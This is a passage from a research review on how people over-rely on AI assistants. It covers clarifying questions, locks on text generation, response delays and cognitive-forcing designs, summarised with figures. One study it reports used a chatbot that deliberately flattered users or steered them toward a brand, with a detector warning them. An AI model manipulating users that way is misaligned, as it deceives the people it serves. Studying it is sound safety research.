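| Accepted the reply unchanged, all replies | 46% | 60% | .024 |
| Accepted the reply unchanged, correct replies | 61% | 76% | .039 |
| Accepted the reply unchanged, faulty replies | 39% | 52% | .034 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 57% | 66% | .12 |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | .14 |
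| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | .075 |

The question group spent about a third less time reviewing each reply. They were also faster when the reply was correct (53 seconds against 76), so the time the control group spent dealing with faults doesn't fully explain the gap. But these figures exclude the time people spent answering the questions, so they don't show that asking saved time overall.

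Some of the extra acceptance was beneficial, because acceptance rose by 15 points for correct replies as well as by 13 points for faulty ones. The control group accepted correct replies 22 points more often than faulty ones, and the question group 24 points more often. By this measure, the questions made people more willing to accept any reply, but no worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports a similar pattern. The 308 people in its experiment relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the answers came with explanations.

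People can also reject a faulty reply without having seen the fault. The control group asked for changes to 61% of the faulty replies. They named the fault in 38% and asked only for something else, such as a different kind of restaurant, in the other 23%. The question group asked for changes to 48%, naming the fault in 30% and asking only for something else in 18%. So about 8 points of the 13-point difference came from the question group reporting fewer faults, and the other 5 came from that group having fewer other complaints, which is what clarifying questions are meant to achieve.

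Neither the 8-point drop in naming faults nor the drop in noticing them was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the questions made people spend less time reading and accept more replies, but it leaves open whether they made people miss more faults overall. Most of the significant results have p-values between .02 and .04, so a larger replication could easily find smaller effects.

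### Faults in the parts the questions covered

The evidence that people missed faults is stronger for the topics the chatbot had asked about. The p-values here compare the two columns for the question group.

| Faulty replies only | Control group | Question group, fault in a part not covered | Question group, fault in a covered part | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 43% | 60% | .019 |
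| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 57% | 59% | 72% | .037 |
| Named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% | .019 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% | .31 |

Each of the 18 faults appeared as often in parts the questions covered as in parts they left out, so the faults in covered parts were not simply harder to find.

When the fault was in the part the questions had left out, the question group named it almost exactly as often as the control group, despite reading for less time. They may therefore not have needed some of the time they saved. The extra acceptance was mostly in the parts the questions had covered. For example, someone who had just chosen to fit their own lock was less likely to object that the bracket would arrive late.

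Zheng and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that a question would draw people's attention to its topic and lead them to check that part of the reply more closely.

People also left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the fault. Some may have decided that the fault didn't matter, since nobody was really waiting for a lock. Others may have overstated what they had seen, because the researchers described each fault before asking whether people had noticed it.

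### Why answering a question might weaken checking

Zheng and colleagues' main explanation builds on conversational grounding, in which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. Someone who answers a question about installation and then sees the answer reflected in the reply may feel that installation is settled and that checking it again is redundant, even though the question was only about who would fit the lock, not when.

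This fits a broader theory of why people accept bad advice from AI. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, overreliance fell when a bonus made a correct answer more valuable. If a question makes an error seem less likely, people expect to gain less from checking.

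People's ratings at the end of the experiment support this account. On seven-point scales, the question group rated the assistant higher on understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9) and reported less need to double-check its plans (5.1 against 5.7). They were also more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9). General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

People checked less without trusting the assistant more. Trust and checking don't always go together. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked them. The correlation was .01, where −1 would mean that the most trusting people always checked least. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, so it could have missed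 a weak link.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, the strongest of which is that the replies suited the question group better. Participants in that group determined two of the three paragraphs through their answers, whereas the software chose the options for the control group at random. A control participant who wanted to fit the lock themselves might have been offered a paid installer, which would be a reason to read that paragraph critically. Zheng and colleagues accept that a better match probably explains part of the result, but argue that it doesn't so easily explain why people felt less need to double-check the reply as a whole. This is not a strong argument, because a reply that mostly suits someone could reassure them about the rest of it.

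The question group may have read faster because they had already thought about two of the three topics, so those paragraphs contained less that was new to them. But familiarity alone wouldn't make a two-week delay more acceptable.

People may also be reluctant to reject something they have put work into. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* indirectly supports this idea.

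In this 2025 paper's experiments, people who wrote longer prompts for an AI writing tool put in more effort and felt more strongly that the text was theirs. But Zheng and colleagues' participants only had to choose between two options and rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7, so effort probably played a small part.

A further experiment could separate the first two explanations by collecting people's preferences a week earlier. One group would get replies that matched their preferences without answering any questions on the day. If that group also accepted more faults, the match would be the cause, and an assistant that remembered its users' preferences would have the same effect as one that asked about them.

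### How many faults must the questions prevent?

In ordinary use, clarifying questions should make some replies better. Zheng and colleagues excluded most of this benefit on purpose. They planted faults in two of every three replies for both groups, so the questions could improve the match with people's preferences but could not reduce the number of broken requirements. This let them measure checking separately, but the experiment can't show whether people end up with more bad decisions when an assistant asks questions.

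That depends on two things:

*accepted faults = share of replies with a fault × share of faulty replies that people accept*

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 replies are faulty when the assistant asks no questions. In the experiment, the control group accepted 39% of faulty replies, which would mean 7.8 accepted faults (20 × 0.39). The question group accepted 52%, so asking questions would have to cut the number of faulty replies by a quarter, to 15, just to keep accepted faults at the same level (15 × 0.52 = 7.8).

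The figure changes with the location of the faults that remain:

| Remaining faults | Share accepted after questions | Faulty replies per 100 at break-even | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in covered parts, as in the experiment | 52% | 15.0 | 25% |
| All in covered parts | 60% | 13.0 | 35% |
| All in parts not covered | 43% | 18.1 | 9% |

Whether people accept a whole reply depends partly on their preferences, so acceptance rates may exaggerate the problem. If we instead use the share of people who left the faulty paragraph unmarked (57% and 66%), the questions would need to prevent only about 14% of the faults.

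Whether clarifying questions can do that depends on what they are about. As a rough comparison, *AM-Bench* estimated how agents working on computer tasks would perform if they received full information whenever they asked for clarification. When the goal was unclear, the share of fully successful runs would rise by 15.3 percentage points. When the restrictions on the agent were unclear or missing, the share of runs that broke one would fall only from about 74% to 70%. That relative reduction of about 6% is smaller than every figure in the table. But the agents seldom asked about restrictions, so an assistant that routinely did might prevent many more violations.

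Counting only accepted faults also leaves out the benefit of accepting good replies. If 20 of every 100 replies were faulty, and the questions didn't reduce that number, people would accept 2.6 more faulty replies (20 × 0.13) and 12 more correct ones (80 × 0.15). Ignoring the time spent answering, the questions would then be worthwhile unless accepting a faulty reply was more than about 4.6 times as bad as an extra round of changes to a correct one. An awkward restaurant booking might fall below that limit, but a wrong dose of medicine would not. At the experiment's fault rate, people would accept 8.7 more faulty replies and only 5 more correct ones, so the planted faults make the questions look worse than they might in a more reliable product.

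Real assistants probably break requirements less than two-thirds of the time, but still often enough to matter. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 291 shopping tasks, such as choosing compatible parts for a computer. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, kept to the budget in 86.3% of them and met every standard, including a clear and accurate explanation, in 61.2%. Newer models may do better.

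People might also check differently if faults were rarer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes using simulated AI suggestions, which were right between 50% and 95% of the time. When the suggestions were very accurate, people were less likely to notice the remaining errors. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same problem in breast screening, where experts missed cancers when 1% of the cases in a set were positive but found the same cancers when 50% were.

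If faults were rare, both groups would therefore probably accept a larger share of them. If people accepted 80% of faults without questions and 90% with them (these figures are also invented), the questions would need to prevent only 11% of faults to break even, because people would miss most of them anyway. But if questions make faults rarer, that may weaken checking further. Neither effect appears in an experiment with a fixed fault rate.

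Higher stakes could make people check more. Participants were checking a short reply against someone else's requirements, with no lock, flat or car of their own at stake. People arranging their own move might check the deposit carefully, however many questions the assistant had asked. They might also have to remember their requirements, which participants could read from a list beside the reply.

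### Keeping the benefit without losing the check

Developers who judge clarifying questions by user satisfaction could miss a drop in how much users check the answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two assistants. Participants rated the assistant that asked for more context as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In an earlier interview, one person said such an assistant made him feel "a little more confident that it wants to know more". The study didn't measure whether people noticed mistakes in the answers. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the group that was more satisfied also accepted more faulty replies.

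Zheng and colleagues make three suggestions, none of which they tested. One is for the assistant to show what its questions have settled. For example, it could note beside the installation paragraph that the paragraph follows the user's choice to fit the lock, but that nobody has compared the delivery time with the deadline. Just marking installation as "covered" could make matters worse by suggesting that it needs no further attention.

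The system could also check its own work more thoroughly on the topics it asked about, since people are less likely to check those themselves. This seems the most promising option, because it takes none of the user's time. The assistant already has a record of what it asked, and for the lock it would only have to compare two weeks with one week, then find a different option before replying. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers included sources, but a link to a source would not have helped with the lock, because the source would have confirmed that the bracket takes two weeks.

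The remaining suggestion is to add friction that is meant to increase checking, such as following the reply with a question that asks the user to compare the proposed schedule with their deadline. "Will the bracket arrive before you need the lock?" sends the user back to the relevant sentence, whereas "Are you happy with this plan?" would probably get a quick yes. Checking questions take effort, so Zheng and colleagues recommend saving them for points where another look is worthwhile.

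## Holding back generated text until the writer has a position

Friction can also come before there is any output to check. In a Google DeepMind experiment, people writing an essay could talk to an AI tutor from the start, but the AI would write text for them only once their own draft contained a position and a supporting point. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) call this Engage-to-Unlock in *Who Thinks First?*. They worry that if generated text comes first, people start from the AI's ideas before developing their own. They also tested how well people judged AI-written text afterwards.

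Each of the 398 participants wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources, two favourable and two critical. They then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Each received $30 for about an hour's work and could go at their own pace.

### How the lock works

The tutor and the text generator were the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different instructions. The tutor could help people clarify what they thought, but was instructed not to suggest a position, supply an argument, judge the essay or write any of it. The text generator could contribute arguments and draft the essay.

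A dial on the screen showed how close the writer was to unlocking the text generator. A complete position and a complete supporting claim each counted for 50%, and an incomplete version of either counted for 25%. For example, "Companies should adopt a four-day week" is a complete position, so it would move the dial to 50%. Adding "because of sleep" might bring it to 75%, while adding "because people who work fewer hours sleep better and make fewer mistakes" might bring it to 100%. At 100%, the writer could switch to the text generator or stay with the tutor.

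A classifier built on a language model labelled the parts of the draft. Su and colleagues tested it on 30 essays with reference labels for seven kinds of element, such as positions, claims and rebuttals. Its F1 score was 91.5% when every element counted equally and 83.6% when every kind counted equally, so it was probably weaker on the rarer kinds. These scores are a rough guide to how often the lock opened at the right moment, because the lock depends on only two of the seven kinds and on whether the claim supports the position. A classifier also cannot measure how much thought went into an argument, so someone could probably open the lock by rewording two sentences from the summaries.

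The paper includes a log of one session. When the participant asked the tutor which strategy was best, it declined to say and pointed back to the sources. The participant sent the tutor six messages. One was "okay, thanks", and most of the others were about whether sleep diaries are reliable. The text generator unlocked after 29 minutes, but the participant never used it. According to the log, it unlocked when the essay reached 200 words and met the criteria, although the paper's description of the rule mentions no minimum length. If length did count, the writer could use the text generator only after writing an essay of the required length.

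### A group that only had to wait

| Group | People | AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 99 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 98 | Text generator from the start |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 107 | Tutor, plus the text generator once the draft qualified |
| Time-matched | 94 | Tutor, plus the text generator after a copied delay |

Su and colleagues included a time-matched group to test whether any effect of Engage-to-Unlock comes from having to write an argument or simply from having extra time with the sources. They gave each participant in this group the unlock time of someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group. If that person had taken 12 minutes, the text generator became available to the matched participant after 12 minutes, even if the page was still blank. Similar results in the two groups would suggest that the delay is enough.

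Many people in the time-matched group had the delay but didn't do the writing, and may not have done the thinking either. Of the 60 who received the text generator, 38 had not yet met the criteria, and 16 of those had written nothing.

But the comparison is weaker than it sounds because Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group separately, after randomly assigning people to the other three groups, so the people in it may have differed from the rest. They needed recorded unlock times to copy, but they could have recruited some new Engage-to-Unlock participants alongside the time-matched group as a check.

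The other 34 time-matched participants never got the text generator. Twelve finished before it was due, eight had matches who never unlocked it, and 14 missed it because a faulty timer stopped at 20 minutes. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, only nine of 107 never got it. The time-matched group's dial also replayed their matches' progress, whereas Engage-to-Unlock participants got accurate feedback on their own drafts, which may itself have helped them.

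The comparison with the standard chatbot is properly randomised but has a different weakness. Engage-to-Unlock both delayed the text generator and added a tutor, and no group had only one of these changes.

### More time writing, less time judging

| Average | Human-only | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
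| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Messages to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching AI text word for word | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Essay length in words | 277 | 308 | 299 | 286 |

Engage-to-Unlock participants wrote for almost five minutes longer than people with the standard chatbot and rated their effort higher (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7). They then spent less time on the passages, and total time did not differ significantly between the groups. They also did not report significantly more frustration or disruption, which is encouraging because people often dislike friction that works.

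The higher number of messages is less impressive than it looks, because about 81% of the Engage-to-Unlock group's messages went to the tutor. Each person sent an average of 6.2 messages to the tutor and 1.5 to the text generator. A tutor that replies with questions will naturally get more messages than a chatbot that supplies a finished essay. Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the text generator sent it a request. For most of the group, the experiment therefore tested writing with a tutor, and it provides little evidence about what people do with generated text once they have a position.

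The essays changed little apart from the smaller share of AI text. Their lengths did not differ significantly, and Engage-to-Unlock essays contained about as many argumentative elements as those written with the standard chatbot (9.7 in both groups), though fewer counterclaims. The essays' content was similarly varied in all four groups, whereas 100 essays that Gemini wrote alone were much more alike. On this measure, the standard chatbot had not made people's essays more uniform, so there was no such effect for the lock to prevent. Nobody graded the essays for quality, so the experiment can't show whether thinking first produced better ones.

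### Faster, but not clearly more accurate

Four of the eight passages were sound. The others either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Participants decided whether each passage was flawed and, if so, how. The first row below is calculated from the other two.

| Flawed passages only | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw noticed | 49% | 49% | 53% |
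| Flaw noticed and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Correctly classified, among those noticed | 78% | 90% | 84% |

The only significant difference in accuracy was on flaws that people had already noticed, which the standard chatbot group classified correctly 78% of the time and the Engage-to-Unlock group 90%. Each person saw four flawed passages. On average, people in both groups noticed about two, and they classified 1.5 correctly with the standard chatbot and 1.8 with Engage-to-Unlock. Thinking first doesn't seem to have helped people notice more flaws. Across all eight passages, accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, while calling every passage sound would have scored 50%.

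The clearer gain is in speed. The Engage-to-Unlock group worked about a fifth faster than people with the standard chatbot, with no detectable loss of accuracy. That would be useful in an office where people review AI text all day, if it held up there. Su and colleagues also report that the group did best on accuracy per minute, but this is a less fair measure because it rewards haste. Someone who gets 64% right in 20 minutes scores 3.2 points per minute, while someone who accepts all eight passages unread in two minutes and gets half of them right scores 25.

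Su and colleagues suggest that the early work on the essay gave people an understanding of the sources that they could use later. The human-only group doesn't fit this explanation well, because its members wrote every word themselves yet took 21 minutes over the passages, nearly as long as people with the standard chatbot. People may instead have set aside about an hour for a fixed-fee job, so those who had spent longer on the essay hurried through the rest. The groups' similar total times fit this explanation, but the time-matched group doesn't. It spent as long writing as the Engage-to-Unlock group, then took almost three minutes longer over the passages.

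The passages were also not the participants' own work. People may be more critical of a stranger's paragraph in a test than of a draft they requested that supports their own argument.

Compared with the time-matched group, Engage-to-Unlock participants sent 2.3 more messages and judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster. Writing time, effort, the share of AI text and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. So most of the differences from the standard chatbot also appeared among people who got the text generator on a timer or never got it. The evidence that making people earn access adds something is weak, and it comes from the non-randomised comparison.

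### A few seconds of waiting

A much simpler form of friction is a slower response. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park, Barber and colleagues varied how long an algorithm took to give advice on simple visual tasks. When it was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to reflect on their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's. One of the cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) also made people wait 30 seconds before seeing an AI suggestion.

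But a delay can also make people trust the system less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them. Slowness had the opposite effect when the predictions came from humans.

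People may now treat chatbots more like humans in this respect. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The length of the wait did not affect how people used the chatbot, including how often they sent prompts. But people who waited only two seconds rated the replies less thoughtful and useful than those who waited longer. Many participants took the longer waits as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

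A pause of a few seconds, meant as friction, could increase overreliance if the person has nothing to do during it. Park and colleagues' participants had a definite question to answer, so they could form an estimate while they waited. Someone waiting for a slogan may just watch the screen and then think more highly of whatever appears.

Giving people more time after the output appears can also help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people were more likely to move away from a wrong AI prediction when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10.

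### Having ideas first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler lock. They asked 60 people for ideas to support a claim, such as that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain health conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half only after saving at least three ideas of their own. As with Engage-to-Unlock, access depended on what the person had done, but the study had no time-matched group.

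| Average | AI from the start | AI after three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Creative confidence, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ownership, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The difference in the number of ideas was not quite significant (p = .063), and the design may explain it. Everyone had to submit at least three ideas. People with AI from the start could reach three with its help and stop, while the others got the AI only after reaching three, with an invitation to add more. The design also partly explains the lower similarity, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen yet. The two groups' ideas were about equally diverse.

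The higher confidence and sense of ownership are more informative, but they may not carry over to other designs. Su and colleagues found no significant difference in ownership when they asked people whether they would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name.

### When time is short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both when participants could use a chatbot and how long they had to work. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted in exchange for an end to the lawsuits against it. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Depending on their group, they could ask the chatbot about the documents during the first third of that time,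 the last third, all of it or none of it.

The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | First third | Throughout | Last third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

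Zhi and colleagues say that having AI from the start helps under time pressure and hurts when there is plenty of time. The effect of timing depended significantly on the deadline, but the comparisons between groups support a narrower conclusion. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. The late group could use the chatbot only for about the last three minutes, and 38% of its members used it little or not at all. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly.

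The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for memory. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout could later summarise 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for those who never had it. The group with the chatbot also opened fewer documents while writing.

One clear benefit of late access, when writers had enough time, was that their essays were less one-sided than those written without AI, while containing about as many arguments. One participant decided against the offer, wrote the essay and then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. The participant then added a passage on the financial relief the offer would bring. This is a good use of a delayed assistant, since the writer already had a position to test against the AI's arguments.

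In this experiment the chatbot became available at a fixed time, whatever the person had written. A delay alone may therefore be enough when people have sources to read, an essay to write and time to do both. The same delay is a handicap close to a deadline. Su and colleagues set no time limit, so their lock was unlikely to do much harm in their study.

### Tasks that don't fit the lock

Engage-to-Unlock works only for tasks where the hard part is forming a position and a program can recognise one. The officer writing the council's text about recycling rules has no position to take. A similar lock could require the officer to enter who the readers are and the three facts they most need, but that is close to a clarifying question, and the system should use the answers to write the text.

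Beginners may know too little to form a position. Su and colleagues gave every participant four short summaries, and 97.5% had a degree, yet nine never met the criteria. Someone writing about an unfamiliar medical condition may need an explanation before they can have a view worth defending, but the tutor's instructions prevented it from giving one. Experts may already have a position when they open the program. A lawyer who settled the argument beforehand must still type it in before the program can take it into account.

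The lock also works only if writers don't turn to another text generator. Su and colleagues blocked copying between the experiment and other windows to discourage participants from using another chatbot. Outside an experiment, a writer can simply open one in a new tab.

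## Friction built into chatbot replies, plans and design ideas

Engage-to-Unlock adds friction once, before the writer gets any generated text. Other tools add it to every suggestion or reply, an approach strongly influenced by a 2021 experiment on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap each time, but for a quarter of the meals it recommended replacing a harmless ingredient instead of the worst one.

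Some people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs. The first hid the recommendation until the person clicked a button. The second had people choose a swap on their own, then let them revise it after seeing the AI's. The third made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
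|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of their choices if they saw the advice at once and in 48% if they used a forcing design. For the complete swap, the rate fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People using the forcing designs still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI.

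Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to performance. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that, on those meals, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

### Who likes it, and who benefits

Buçinca and her colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but their ratings did not differ significantly for willingness to use the system often (3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs, 3.78 for immediate advice) or for trust in it (3.72 and 3.91). The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another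 in their effects or ratings.

The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation, which is that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen even if forcing had no effect on anyone's opinion of the system, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant gain. The researchers warn that forcing may therefore give the most help to people who already have an advantage.

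However, both groups got much better at removing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The group high in need for cognition (how much people enjoy thinking) rose from 8% to 29%, and the low group rose from 9% to 26%. The low group was nearly as good at spotting the bad advice but had more trouble finding the best replacement. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition when they used AI advice on loans, but that study varied the explanations, not the friction.

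### When a pause doesn't help

Later results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 373 people received AI advice about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the advice introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One likely reason is that people can spot a food they missed by looking at a plate again, but rereading a patient's file may not help them judge whether the patient might become violent.

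Results in medicine, where the idea began, are similarly mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) reports that mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes in written cases. But training medical students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors. *Who Does What* (2026) cites research in which forcing made people defer more to automated advice, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

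In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or favoured a particular brand. For some participants, a cartoon dog gave a warning whenever a separate model detected such manipulation. Others also had to write a response to the warning.

Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. The plain warning reduced this significantly, to 53.7%. People who had to write a response followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from writing, but the plain warning took less work and showed no sign of being less effective.

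In the blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022), who signs with only a first name, suggests using a simple interruption as a baseline. If it works as well as an elaborate set of questions, the questions add nothing. Jessica also expects more difficulty when people are already thinking carefully but start from a mistaken belief, since telling them to think won't correct it.

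### Six frictions for a chatbot

People given advice about a meal only have to accept or reject it, but people writing with a chatbot can ask again, copy the reply or rewrite it. Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction with 24 people in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote six of the paragraphs with a different friction each, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI.

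Afterwards, people tried to recall what they had written and to recognise one of their own sentences among three false ones. The table compares each condition with the ordinary chatbot, where people rated their sense of owning the text at an average of 2.00 out of 5.

| Condition | How it worked | Rise in ownership | Better recall? | Better recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum prompt | The user wrote at least 20 words and got a reply about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Yes | No |
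| Own reply first | The user drafted a reply before the chatbot gave feedback and added to it | 1.04 | No | No |
| Holding keys | The text was blurred unless the user held down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Timed viewing | The user moved a slider to see the text for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| One-sentence replies | The chatbot gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Questions only | The chatbot replied with questions that challenged the user's ideas | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
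| No AI | The user wrote alone | 2.71 | Yes | No |

All six frictions significantly increased workload, time and ownership. Each paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The minimum prompt added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the time, and questions added 2.96 minutes.

The last row complicates the case for friction, because people who wrote alone finished faster on average than with any of the frictions, felt more ownership and remembered the most. Someone who wants only those benefits could write without a chatbot. But these texts were very short and required no research, so the chatbot had little to contribute. Chen and Gero also didn't measure the quality of the writing, so their results would not show whether the chatbot improved it.

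### Work on the text, or work on the interface

Having to hold down keys or read replies before they disappeared mostly made people struggle with the screen. One participant couldn't scroll because the keys occupied both hands. Another said the disappearing text left them thinking about "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. A third gave up on the timed replies and wrote the paragraph alone, which would raise anyone's sense of ownership, but only because the chatbot had become a nuisance to use.

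People put more of their effort into the writing when the chatbot replied in single sentences. They sent it an average of six messages, compared with two to the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, and so still had to put the paragraph together. A chatbot that only asked questions had a similar effect, because it supplied no text to copy. It suited people who hadn't yet made up their minds, but one participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting facts and found the questions frustrating.

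The recognition scores imply that all 24 participants recognised their sentence after one-sentence replies and 23 did after questions only, compared with 15 after using the ordinary chatbot. Part of this gain may come from less copying rather than better memory, because GPT-4o both powered the chatbots and wrote the false sentences. A sentence in the participant's own style would stand out among the false ones more than a sentence copied from the chatbot would.

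Writing a reply first was the least frustrating of the six but the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the fairly complete text the chatbot built on it. The minimum prompt kept users writing more than the chatbot throughout. One participant said that, as a result, most of the points came from their own thoughts, but another called it a bad trade to "supply 100 words to get back 50".

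That bargain also led to the most obvious cheating. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, although the software tried to prevent this. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. In the designs that used held keys or timed viewing, people asked for summaries short enough to take in before the text vanished. This was sensible and may have made them decide what they needed, but neither design required them to think about whether the text was right.

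### Questions about an AI's plan

A plan such as Claude Code's is useful only to someone who reads it critically. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing questions help people do this. They had 214 people review AI-written plans, and drafts that followed them, for five writing tasks such as analysing reviews of an app and tidying up council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones), which carried over into the draft.

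| Group | People | What they did before their final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption question, then the what-if questions |

The questions appeared only after people had seen the plan and the draft and rated how ready both were to use, so the experiment tested the effect of reconsidering finished work. A question asked before the AI writes anything might have a different effect, because the person would have no polished draft to reassure them.

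In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance between any two groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the assumptions group didn't differ significantly from the control, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

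The researchers treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust in the output. The assumptions group changed its ratings significantly more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they said the process had made them think critically. The group with both sets of questions found them more helpful than the two groups with only one set found theirs, but it did not accept significantly fewer faults.

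A second analysis appears to contradict the main result. Ghosh and colleagues report that, after similar adjustments, people in the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. This analysis may have accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. That would explain why it puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and why it makes the faulty tasks look easier than the sound ones when the raw results show they were harder. If so, the analysis would support the assumption question, but only a check of the data could confirm the error.

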